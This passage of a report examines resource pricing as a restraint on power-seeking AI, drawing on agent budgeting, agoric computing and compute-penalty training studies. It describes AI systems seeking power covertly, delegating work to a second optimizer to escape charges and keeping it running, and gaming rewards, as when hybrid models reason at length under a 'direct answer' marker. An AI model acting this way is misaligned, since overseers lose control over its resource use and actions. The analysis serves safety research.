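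| Goodwill | Survey score | Clients | Slow and noisy; the system can influence the answers |
| Access rights | Permission | Operator's access list | Permissions differ enormously in what they allow |
| Influence, retained knowledge, future options | None agreed | Nobody | No accepted measure to check against |

### What writers on power-seeking worry about

Writers on power-seeking AI focus on a different set of resources and actions. A system might try to obtain computing power, money, human labour, or control of automated factories and other infrastructure. It might also improve its own abilities, develop new technology, break into computers, hide its activities, gain social influence, coordinate with copies of itself, or acquire the means to cause destruction.

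Only computing power and money clearly appear on both lists, and even these are easy to meter only when the system gets them through accounts the operator can see. Labour and infrastructure partly belong on both. If a system hires people or rents a factory, the payments leave a record, but it may also get people to work for it through promises, persuasion or threats. Influence, secrecy and coordination have no unit of measurement.

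A price can discourage some of these activities indirectly, because they need measurable inputs. Developing a new technology may take laboratories, staff and a lot of computing, and training a more capable successor takes processors and electricity. But the charge depends on the resources the system uses, not on the power it gains. A message that persuades a minister to change a policy might use 500 tokens, the same as a message about a dinner reservation. Resource prices therefore work best against routes to power that use a lot of resources, and a more capable system may be better at finding routes that use few.

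### Consumption, holding and access

A developer can charge a system for using up a resource, for holding it, or for having access to it. An electricity bill is mostly a charge for consumption, rent is a charge for holding, and a membership fee is a charge for access. If the developer charges only for consumption, the system can hoard resources at no charge.

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ARL-Tangram*, measured how much reserved hardware goes unused while training language-model agents. When an agent practises a coding task, the training software typically gives each attempt its own simulated computer and reserves processors for it from start to finish. On average, the attempts used these computers only 47% of the time. The processors sat idle for the rest, mostly while the model was generating text. In another training job, GPUs reserved for 12 models that helped to score the agent's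 attempts averaged less than 3% activity.

The engineers' software made the reservations, so no agent had chosen to hoard anything, but the figures still show how much a consumption meter can leave out. Suppose a processor costs $1 an hour and an agent holds it for ten hours but uses it for 4.7. A consumption charge comes to $4.70, and keeping the processor idle for another ten hours adds nothing. A holding charge comes to $10, and the extra ten hours would raise it to $20.

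Holding charges also help when the accounting period is long. If holding the $12,000 machine from the earlier example costs more per task than the $6 it saves, buying it loses money no matter how long the period is.

Xiao and colleagues built a scheduler that lends resources for a single action, such as running a test. It cut the external resources needed by up to 71.2%. Processors return to the common pool after each action, but memory stays reserved for the whole attempt because the simulated computer would otherwise lose its state. A developer who adds a charge for holding resources has to allow for such cases, or the agent may discard things it will soon have to rebuild.

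The scheduler also records separately how much processor capacity, GPU capacity, memory, network bandwidth and outside-service quota an action uses. That is enough for scheduling, which only has to keep each amount within its limit. An objective has to combine the amounts into one number, so the developer must decide how much a gigabyte of memory held for a minute counts relative to one web search.

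Access is the hardest of the three to charge for, because a permission, even a password to a thousand servers, consumes nothing until someone uses it. The operator can count the permissions it has granted and charge a system for each hour it keeps one, which gives the system a reason to return those it does not need. But a flat fee is the same for an administrator's password as for permission to read a single file, and setting different fees requires some way to measure how much power each permission gives.

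### The software around a model

An agent's resource use also depends on its harness, the software that assembles the model's input, stores notes between calls, runs tools and checks results. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of this resource use. It holds the model's ability fixed and charges for model calls, input and output tokens, tool use, checks, and transfers between stored memory and the model's active context (the text it can use directly). It also counts the capacity of the context and the memory. Every piece of task content must come from the input, a declared constant, or a charged call to a model or tool. This rule is a version of the coverage requirement because it prevents the harness from doing part of the reasoning without being charged.

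Two harnesses can run the same model on the same task and use very different numbers of tokens. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which produces 1,000 tokens and depends only on the step before. If the harness sends the model the whole history every time, the input adds up to about 5 million tokens. If it sends only the latest result, the total is about 100,000. A token charge on the model would not remove this waste if the harness decides what to send, so the charge has to apply to whichever component makes that decision.

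The theory also shows that storage can replace computation. For one family of calculations on n values, the number of model calls grows in proportion to n²/(C + S) + n, where C is the number of values that fit in the context and S the number that fit in memory. Ignoring constant factors, a calculation on 1,000 values takes about 101,000 calls if the context and memory together hold only 10 of them, and about 2,000 if they hold all of them. A developer who charges for calls but not for storage therefore gives the system a reason to keep everything it has worked out. An operator can measure how many gigabytes the system stores, but not what the stored knowledge might make possible later.

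Zhao and colleagues tested parts of the theory on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one experiment, they used development data to forecast how often an agent should stop to check its work at different prices per check. The forecast interval was the best one at every price they tested. In another experiment, on chained mathematics problems, giving the model a whole task in one call used much less input than going step by step but produced less reliable answers. A charge on input tokens would favour the single call unless the objective also penalised wrong answers enough.

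### Forecasting the charge

A planning system can respond to a charge for resource use only if it can forecast the charge before it acts. If it expects to use half as much of a resource as it actually will, it plans as though the price were half as high. Developers who score finished attempts in training don't need a forecast, because they can subtract a charge for what each attempt used, and customers comparing products can look at past bills.

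Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether language-model agents can make such forecasts. They distinguish an internal budget, which covers the agent's own computation and consists mainly of tokens, from an external budget for what its actions commit in the world, such as money, time and stock. Three of their four test environments use internal budgets:

- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, with a budget of 2,500 tokens.
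- Search-R1 consists of questions that may need several searches, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench asks agents to fix reported problems in real software, in at most 160 turns.

In the fourth, Warehouse, the agent manages a manufacturer's stock, production and credit over 24 simulated weeks, with limits on spending, time and storage space.

The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all of which now have successors. Each model first worked through the tasks with no budget enforced while the researchers recorded the resources it used. They then showed the model its own record up to a given turn. It had to estimate a range for the resources it would still need or say that it could no longer finish within the budget. Making the forecasts afterwards kept the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the task.

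Models that were better at the tasks were not much better at predicting the tasks' cost. On SWE-bench, Opus solved 71.9% of the problems, but its predicted ranges contained the true remaining cost 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and its ranges contained the true cost 44.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget-awareness. They use budget-awareness to mean the accuracy of the ranges in one place and predictions of whether the task would succeed in another, so the figure is best treated as rough evidence of a weak link.

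In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. Stopping an attempt as soon as the model classed it as impossible would still have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

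These agents were not charged for what they used, so the experiment does not show how they would behave under a price. It does suggest that a planner with the same habits would start too many expensive tasks and abandon them too late. The problem is smaller when benefits arrive gradually. The slot machine player described earlier needs to know only the price of the next ticket, not the total bill. But a half-finished software repair may be worth nothing, so the agent has to judge at the start whether the whole job is worth its cost.

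Training helps with part of this. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on worked examples from Sokoban, and its accuracy at predicting whether an attempt would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting cost ranges was harder. The model's ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time before any training and 47% of the time after further training by reinforcement learning. The same model reached 78.5% when trained to forecast spending in Warehouse, but skills learned in one environment carried over poorly to another. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely, as the model either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

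The forecast need not come from the agent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their token use before starting work, and the predictions had only a weak-to-moderate correlation with actual use. Most of the cost came from text the agents read, not text they wrote, so it depended heavily on files and test results they had not yet seen when they made their predictions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a cheap probe could predict the token cost of a new coding task. An operator could run such a probe first and give the agent the estimate before it starts work.

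## How charges pass between services

A service may use few resources itself while causing other services to use many. If each service is charged only for its own processing, the service that makes a request is therefore not charged for most of the resources the request uses. Those charges have to be passed back to that service to affect its decision to make the request.

### One request through three levels

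Suppose a client asks a contract-review service to check a lease governed by Japanese law. The review service spends $2 on its own processing and asks a research service what the law requires. The research service spends $3 and orders two translations at $5 each. The request uses $15 of resources in total.

| Service | Own spending | Total it reports if every level passes on its full cost | Total it reports if the research service leaves out translation |
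|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Research | $3 | $13 | $3 |
| Review | $2 | $15 | $5 |

In the last column, the review service's objective subtracts only a third of the true cost. If the review service could look up the same law in a commercial database for $6, it would still choose the research service, because that appears to cost $3 when it really costs $13. It would also order a second round of research worth $4 to the client, which would appear to gain $1 but actually lose $9.

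If the research service's own objective still subtracts the missing $10, it has reason to order fewer translations for each request, but the review service has no reason to send fewer requests. If no objective subtracts the $10, translation is free to both services.

### Agoric computing

Drexler worked on this problem with Mark Miller three decades before his report on AI services. Their 1988 paper, *Markets and Computation*, proposes running software as a market, an approach they called "agoric", from the Greek word for a meeting and market place. Programs of any size buy and sell processor time, storage and one another's services. Each program charges the program it serves for its costs, perhaps plus a royalty, and the user pays the final bill.

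Their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, sets out rules for such a market. Under the simplest rule, every request carries access to the client's expense account. The receiving program pays its costs from that account and includes the same account in any requests it sends. In the lease example, the research and translation services would both draw on the account behind the original request, so the client would always be charged for the translation. A client can limit its spending by opening a new account with a fixed sum, but this may cut off useful work. It can also estimate the cost of similar requests by using a "shadow account", which forwards charges while keeping a running total.

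The market auctions processor time one slice at a time. A program that is not running cannot raise its bid and could get stuck in an ordinary auction, so Miller and Drexler let bids rise automatically, at a rate the program chooses when it enters. The highest bidder runs and pays the second-highest bid, which removes the incentive to guess what rivals will offer. If slices sell for a steady 20 cents and a program's bid rises from zero by 1 cent per slice, the program runs about once every 20 slices. A more urgent program can choose a faster rise and pay more on average.

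The owner of storage charges rent, which is also set by auction and is collected in advance. A program that cannot pay loses its space. Some programs are worth keeping even though nobody has used them yet, such as one containing contingency plans for an asteroid strike, and these charge their clients a retainer. Each client would rather let the others pay it, so Miller and Drexler propose adding a surcharge to every use and distributing the proceeds among the clients in proportion to the retainers they paid.

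These rules ensure that somebody pays, but they do not by themselves make anybody economise. The basic programs in *Incentive Engineering* ignore prices because ordinary software has to finish its work reliably. Miller and Drexler note that programs at some other level must therefore be willing to delay or give up work that costs more than it is worth. Similarly, passing bills up a chain of AI services restrains resource use only if the bills reach an objective that subtracts them.

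Miller and Drexler expected small programs to group into the equivalent of firms, because accounting for every tiny transaction would cost more than it saved. Agoric computing never became the normal way to write software. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why didn't agoric computing become popular* argues that programmers got most of the benefits without rewriting everything as a market, and that cloud computing is much the same idea applied to whole applications.

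### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum built the Hayek machine, a small economy of programs named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, to see whether rules about property and money could make the programs solve problems together. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, Baum (1999) reported that the machine could learn to solve block-stacking problems of any size if it received simple features of the problem and rewards for partial progress. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) describe a later version that received a reward only for a complete solution.

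At any moment, one program owns the whole problem. Every program works out which moves it would make, estimates the value of the result and bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, makes its moves and collects any reward from the problem as well as the next winning bid. A program that brings the blocks closer to a solution can sell the problem for more than it paid.

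The economy has three rules: everything has an owner, programs trade only voluntarily, and any money one program pays goes to another. The exception to the third rule is a small tax on each instruction a program executes, which favours programs that compute less. Rich programs create altered copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. The machine deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

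In the main task, the Hayek machine must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks. With a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks, it solved 100-block problems almost every time, and its best run solved almost 90% of 200-block problems. Baum and Durdanovic trained a neural network for comparison, which solved eight-block problems with the same function on an easier version of the task. Without the function, the Hayek machine solved problems of about 50 blocks. Other versions learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 puzzles from Rush Hour, a commercial game about moving cars out of a traffic jam.

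Relaxing the rules made these results worse. When Baum and Durdanovic let programs create money, the economy learned to exploit the loophole instead of solving hard problems. They also weakened property rights by choosing the winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, so an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the problem by outbidding everyone else. In these runs, the economy never solved problems with more than six blocks and made no progress on the cube.

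When the tax on computation drained money too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs, so the tax helped only while it was small compared with the rewards. The experiment is better evidence about giving credit for useful work than about restraining powerful systems, because its programs survived by accumulating money and the software prevented them from stealing.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Qu and colleagues rebuilt the machine with language-model agents. Each agent has its own instructions and a fixed bid, pays the previous winner when it acts, and disappears if it goes bankrupt. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to about 128 output tokens each improved from 15.9% to 57.0% after training. The same model working alone without those limits scored 51.9%. Agents can also pay rent between episodes, but every agent pays the same amount, so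 rent discourages keeping useless agents more than it discourages long answers.

### Setting the price

Passing charges upward accurately doesn't determine how high they should be. The simplest choice is to charge market cost, meaning what the operator pays a supplier. This gives the system a reason to stop where the operator would want it to, provided its objective values the result correctly.

*Markets and Computation* instead defines the cost of a resource as its opportunity cost, the value of its best alternative use. For a processor, this may be higher than the electricity bill if it would otherwise run a valuable job, but close to zero if it would otherwise sit idle overnight. Charging opportunity cost encourages systems to postpone less urgent work and use spare capacity. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues,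 2025) describes an auction at Google in which minimum prices depend on how busy the machines are, which steers users towards under-used ones.

Charging little for idle capacity is an efficient way to fill machines but a poor way to restrain a system that can always find a use for another one. *Incentive Engineering* warns that if storage were free, nothing would limit how much software moved onto a machine, and programs would save every result they might need again. A low price restrains a system least when much capacity is idle, which is also when the system could take the most.

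Drexler allows a third choice, a weight that developers set to shape the system regardless of what the resource costs. The table applies all three choices to the earlier examples in which success is worth 100 points. It assumes a market cost of 2 points per unit, an idle-machine cost of 0.01 and a shaping weight of 10.

| Price per unit | Use with exponential benefit | Use with inverse-power benefit |
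|---|---|---|
| Market cost: 2 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Idle-machine cost: 0.01 | 17.0 | 292 |
| Shaping weight: 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The shaping weight keeps use low even when machines are idle, but it leaves some worthwhile work undone. A developer can also charge more for a system's own computation than for calls to other services. Drexler argues that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will not develop the same ability internally, so it will use that ability through a call that people can identify. The price difference could strengthen this effect.

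When costs pass through several levels, the developer should apply the weight only once. Doubling the price of the resources in the lease example raises the total from $15 to $30. If each service instead doubles its whole bill before passing it on, the translation service charges $20, the research service charges $46 and the review service reports $96. Royalties compound in the same way. Under either practice, the review service would avoid useful research only because the work passes through other services.

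### Building a second optimizer

A system might also avoid the charge by getting another system to do the work. Arbital compares this to a clever person who grows lazy and builds an AI because that is easier than doing the job. Building a second AI that optimises hard may take little effort, so a limit on the first system's effort would not rule it out.

In the exponential example, a system that does the job itself uses 6.4 units and ends with a net score of 83. Suppose it could instead use one unit to launch a second system that uses 1,000 units and makes success practically certain. If the first system is charged only for the launch, delegation scores 98 and is the better plan. If it is also charged for everything the second system uses, delegation scores about −1,900. With this full charge, the V/p limit again applies to the whole plan, and delegation is worthwhile only when the second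 system does the job more efficiently.

This reply works only if the first system can predict the charge. Language-model agents already tend to underestimate their own costs, and the costs of a newly built system that works in its own way could be harder to predict.

The reply also weakens when the second system keeps running after the task ends. Suppose it uses five units during the task, then one unit an hour for the next year. The first system is charged 12 points, including the launch, but the remaining 8,760 units fall outside its accounting period. If shutting the second system down takes any effort, the first system scores slightly better by leaving it on.

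Developers could keep counting charges after they stop counting benefits. The first system would then be charged 17,520 points for leaving the second system on, so it would have reason to switch the second system off. But the first system would also have a stake in what happens after its task ends. If the operator wanted to keep the second system for another job, the first would have reason to prevent this unless the operator took over the charges.

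Another remedy is to collect payment in advance. The landlords in *Incentive Engineering* take a deposit that covers clearing the storage when a tenant leaves. A system that launches another could similarly pay upfront for a fixed running time and the shutdown, so that the whole cost falls within the task. Something outside both systems has to stop the second one when its time runs out. Eviction for unpaid rent would not be enough, because a program that earns money from other clients can pay the rent and stay.

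Even complete accounting answers only part of the objection. Under Arbital's proposal, the optimising power of any system that an AI creates would count against that AI's own limit. A resource charge covers processors and electricity, so a second system that uses little of either to find an extreme plan incurs only a small charge.

### Budgets that sub-agents inherit

Several recent designs track every agent that a request creates, directly or through other agents. Most use caps to limit resource use, but pricing it requires the same records of which agent launched which.

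*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with an incident from late 2025 in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Under the paper's rule, the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents cannot add up to more than its own. The sub-agents can divide their shares further under the same rule. In 50 trials with three agents researching a topic, the allocations never broke this rule, but one agent used 56,000 tokens on a 40,000-token budget before the software stopped it. A single model call can exceed the limit because its token count is available only when the call ends.

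A stricter version of the rule requires an agent's budget to cover its own spending plus its sub-agents' budgets. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this keeps the total spending of all the agents within the first agent's budget. An agent without sub-agents spends no more than its own budget. If each sub-agent and all the agents below it stay within that sub-agent's budget, then the parent and all the agents below it stay within the parent's budget. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the first agent.

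The software has to carry out this arithmetic correctly while many agents act at once. Suppose two sub-agents share a $10 budget. Both check the balance, see $10 and spend $8 each, for a total of $16. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and reproduced this kind of error in a test. A shared budget without a lock went over its limit in all 30 runs, while three versions that locked or properly divided the budget never did. Dividing a budget can also go wrong. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget, but an early release accepted negative allowances, so handing over work could increase the parent's budget.

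Some designs bear directly on the delegation objection. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, a parent lends part of its budget to each sub-agent, and retiring an agent also retires everything below it. A sub-agent therefore cannot keep running after its parent is retired, as long as it stays inside the harness. *AESP* (2026), a payment system for agents, also subtracts every sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget. It requires a human signature to create a new sub-agent, so a system needs a person's consent to build a second optimizer.

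Closing an account safely is harder when messages between machines get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a budget that allows two payments, one each by workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the confirmation never arrives, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the parent. B spends the returned allowance, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments.

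Zhu and Wang keep A's allowance reserved until reliable evidence shows whether the payment happened, or write it off permanently. A timeout alone never releases the money. They contrast this with EpochX, a marketplace where agents hire one another. EpochX sets aside the reward for each task and pays it when the client accepts the work, but it has no comparable proof covering crashes and lost messages. Their own proof holds only if every payment goes through a gateway that checks it against the budget.

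## What happens when models are trained with compute costs

Researchers have trained neural networks with a penalty for computation since at least 2016, and have done so with many language models since early 2025. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether pricing a resource makes a system use less of it. Unlike the planners in the earlier examples, the trained models may have learned to use less computation without weighing any costs.

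Alex Graves's adaptive computation time (2016) applies to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and normally spend the same number of steps on each. Graves added an output that sets the probability of taking another step, and included computation time in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = prediction error + τ × steps used

Here τ is the penalty for each step. If τ is 0.01, training favours an extra step that cuts the error by 0.03 and discourages one that cuts it by 0.005. The later PonderNet penalises a network for deviating from a preset distribution in which each further step is less likely by a constant factor. In effect, this is a constant penalty per step minus a bonus for varying the number of steps. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* mentions exploration incentives as a difference from Graves's method, and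 this bonus is one of them.

### How a length penalty works

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so its computation grows with the number of tokens it produces. Developers can penalize those tokens during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) uses a simple formula in which a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − γL, where γ is the penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. At γ = 0.0001, a correct answer earns 0.9 if it takes 1,000 tokens and 0.5 if it takes 5,000.

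This formula takes most from hard problems, where even the shortest correct solution may be long. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead compare each correct answer with the model's other correct answers to the same problem. A correct answer earns

1 − α σ((L − mean)/SD)

where the mean and standard deviation (SD) are those of the correct answers' lengths, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The charge can never exceed α, which is less than 1, so a correct answer always beats a wrong one.

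Suppose α is 0.2 and the model attempts a problem four times. Three attempts are correct, at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and earn rewards of 0.955, 0.9 and 0.845. The fourth is wrong and earns 0. The training software compares each reward with the average of the other three, which gives differences of +0.37, +0.30, +0.23 and −0.90. It then makes the tokens in each attempt more or less likely, in proportion to that attempt's difference. All three correct answers become more likely, even the longest.

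Without the wrong attempt, the differences would be +0.08, 0 and −0.08, and training would push the model away from the long answer and towards the short one. The charge therefore shortens answers mainly on problems the model already solves reliably.

Penalising wrong answers for length as well would make a quick failure score better than a slow one, so training would favour failing quickly on problems the model rarely solves. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested a length reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both with the reward limited to correct answers and with it available to all answers. Limiting it to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter output. When wrong answers could also earn the reward, a short wrong answer and a long correct one scored similarly, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers.

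Some designs fall between penalizing all answers equally and penalizing only correct ones. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) sets base penalties of 0, 0.08 and 0.20 for direct, concise and deep reasoning, and a wrong answer incurs a quarter of the penalty. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies its length penalty only to correct answers but gives −1 to any response that exceeds the maximum length, so an overlong response scores lower than a wrong answer within the limit.

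If a compute penalty is deducted only from the reward for correct answers, the model loses nothing for compute used on failed attempts. A penalty of 0.1 then lowers its average reward by 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, but by only 0.005 when it succeeds one time in twenty. The model therefore has little reason to abandon a nearly hopeless problem early, whereas a planner penalized for all the compute it used would have a strong reason to.

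Arora and Zanette's formula also has no fixed penalty per token. If all the model's answers became twice as long, the mean and standard deviation of their lengths would double too, and every reward would stay the same. The formula rewards answers that are shorter than the model's usual ones, but it doesn't set a length at which further reasoning stops being worthwhile.

### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

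Arora and Zanette trained two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the 7-billion-parameter version, on 3,200 mathematics problems. Training took only 100 rounds, or about 20 hours. On MATH500, a standard set of fairly hard problems, a length penalty of α = 0.1 cut the larger model's average output from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and its accuracy by 1%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder competition, α = 0.2 cut its average output from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and its accuracy by 2%. The examination has only 30 problems, so such a small difference is uncertain even with ten attempts at each. When asked "How much is 1+1?", the original model reasoned for more than a page, while a model trained with the penalty answered within a few tokens.

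The savings were largest on easy problems, as the update rule would suggest. Compared with the same training at α = 0, a charge of α = 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but only 22% on the AIME. Answers to the harder problems became shorter even without a charge, so comparing a model trained with the charge only to the original model would overstate the charge's effect. Arora and Zanette suspect that answers became shorter without a charge because the models had never been through reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy.

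They also prove that the penalty preserves accuracy if the model can learn to answer every problem correctly every time, because there is then no trade-off between accuracy and saving tokens. Their real models did show a trade-off, and lower values of α gave higher accuracy but saved fewer tokens.

Later work has mostly refined the penalty. *Leash* (2025) adjusts it during training, and cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on the 2024 and 2025 AIME from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) varies the penalty according to what each chunk of reasoning does. L1, described in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), instead rewards a model for keeping to a length stated in the prompt.

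Shorter reasoning also contains a different mix of behaviours. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to classify models' reasoning behaviours on AIME problems. As responses shortened, the share of backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, fell from over 30% to just above 10%. Words associated with self-reflection also became rarer per token. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models backtracked less when it was unnecessary, since the core reasoning behaviours remained.

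That may well be right for these problems, but a count of backtracking cannot separate useless rechecks from those that would have caught an error. It also does not show whether a person could still follow the shorter reasoning.

### Charging for tool calls

A model that can search the web or run code can also be trained to make fewer tool calls. *OTC*, short for "optimal tool calls" (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls as the number of calls, m, rises. In one version, used for search, the factor is cos(mπ/(2m + 4)). A correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four, while a wrong answer earns 0. A second version, OTC-GRPO, compares the number of calls with the fewest that have produced a correct answer to the same question.

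Wang and colleagues compared their results with those of models trained for correctness alone using other researchers' methods. With 7 billion parameters, the model charged for searching made far fewer searches with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of that reduction may come from the prompt, which they also changed to tell the model to search only when necessary. A smaller model lost accuracy, as did a mathematics model charged for running code, although they describe the mathematics results as preliminary. *AdaTIR* (2026) tested the OTC method separately and reported accuracy losses of up to 14.2%. Its own charge, which depends on a problem's difficulty, cut calls on the 2024 AIME by 44.4% while accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points.

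Models can often make fewer calls without losing accuracy because many of their calls achieve nothing. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may need many searches, files and calculations. Using a language model as judge, they found that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

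Ye and colleagues then set a reference budget for each training task by having a model reduce a known successful attempt to its essential steps. Harder tasks have larger budgets, so each call uses a smaller share of the total. One call uses a third of a budget of three but a tenth of a budget of ten. Repeated calls count twice, and failing to find required evidence counts as extra budget use. Budget use determines a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 that multiplies the reward for a correct answer. Failed attempts receive some reward for the evidence they found, but always less than a successful attempt.

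These budgets stay fixed throughout training, so a model's behavior cannot change the standard it is held to. Each prompt could also carry a tag for low or high effort, with a larger penalty per call under the low tag, so that one model learned two ways of working. The table gives some results for both methods. The first three rows start from models trained only for correctness, and the last two start from untrained base models.

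| Charge | Model | Test | Average calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first version | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA (search) | 3.7 → 1.5 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions (search) | 1.7 → 1.0 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, second version | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 (code) | 2.0 → 0.6 | 26.7% → 20.0% |
| Ye and colleagues, low effort | Qwen3.5-27B | GAIA | 10.7 → 5.2 | 51.3% → 57.4% |
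| Same | Qwen3.5-9B | GAIA | 8.3 → 3.4 | 40.2% → 39.8% |

More than half of the 9-billion-parameter model's saving came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls. Almost all of those attempts had failed, and often the model had been repeating itself. But according to the judge, 21% of the calls that the trained model no longer made had been necessary. The same model lost accuracy on each of four sets of shorter questions, which offer less waste to remove. On one of them, 2Wiki, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% under the low-effort tag.

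The reduction in calls came from training and not just from the instruction to use less effort. When Ye and colleagues put the low-effort tag in the untrained model's prompt, the model made 1.25 fewer calls per question and lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. The trained model made 4.84 fewer calls and lost 0.4 points.

Training can also reduce tool use without an explicit penalty. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained models to use tools for working with images, and the average number of calls per example fell from about 0.63 to between 0.10 and 0.12. The researchers attribute this to training for reward, which they say implicitly penalised unnecessary calls.

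### Where the work goes

A model that makes fewer calls may be doing the same work in another way. One of Wang and colleagues' test questions asks whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. The uncharged model searched three times. A model trained with the first version of the charge combined the question into one search, which is a real saving. A model trained with the second version did not search and answered correctly from memory, listing operas by each composer.

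Wang and colleagues regard this as an improvement. A later version of their paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, describes heavy tool use as "cognitive offloading", in which models rely on tools instead of their own reasoning. Responses also became shorter during training with the first version, so those models were not replacing searches with long, unpenalized reasoning.

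However, relying on memory instead of search can reduce accuracy. On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require combining facts, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the second version made 0.8 searches per question instead of 3.6, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25%.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that, with no penalty on reasoning or tool calls, agents that thought for longer before acting made fewer calls, and that over 70% of those calls succeeded. Penalizing only tool calls could therefore encourage longer reasoning, and penalizing only tokens could encourage more calls.

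There are limits to this exchange, because thinking for longer does not reliably supply facts that a model lacks. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 194 faulty programs to repair, with different combinations of extra planning, information and test feedback. The benefits partly overlapped. But the gain in the share of tests passed from extra planning ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 13, depending on the model, while a specification of what the program should do raised the share by 6 to 14 points.

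Hybrid models, which can either write out their thinking first or answer directly, provide the clearest case of reasoning moving from a penalized part of the output to an unpenalized one. Some developers train these models to think only when necessary by giving a larger reward for correct answers in the direct mode. The training software classifies each response by its first token. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) points out that a model can start a response with the marker for a direct answer and then reason at length anyway. After the first stage of training with one such method, AutoThink, responses marked as non-thinking, which earned the larger reward when correct, averaged 10,845 tokens on the 2024 AIME, only 9% fewer than the 11,976 for those marked as thinking.

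Hybrid models do some of this even without a compute penalty. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B averages 4,062 tokens on the same exam with thinking mode off, and often reasons in the visible answer. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained three hybrid models to answer better with thinking mode off. They measured how the models' internal activity differs between the two modes, then reversed the shift towards thinking-mode activity that training had caused. This removed 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain across nine trained versions.

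*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also concludes that much of the improvement from such training comes from thinking that reappears in the direct mode. These models were trained without a length penalty, so accuracy alone was enough to move reasoning into the direct mode, which supposedly had none. A penalty on the thinking mode would add another incentive for this shift.

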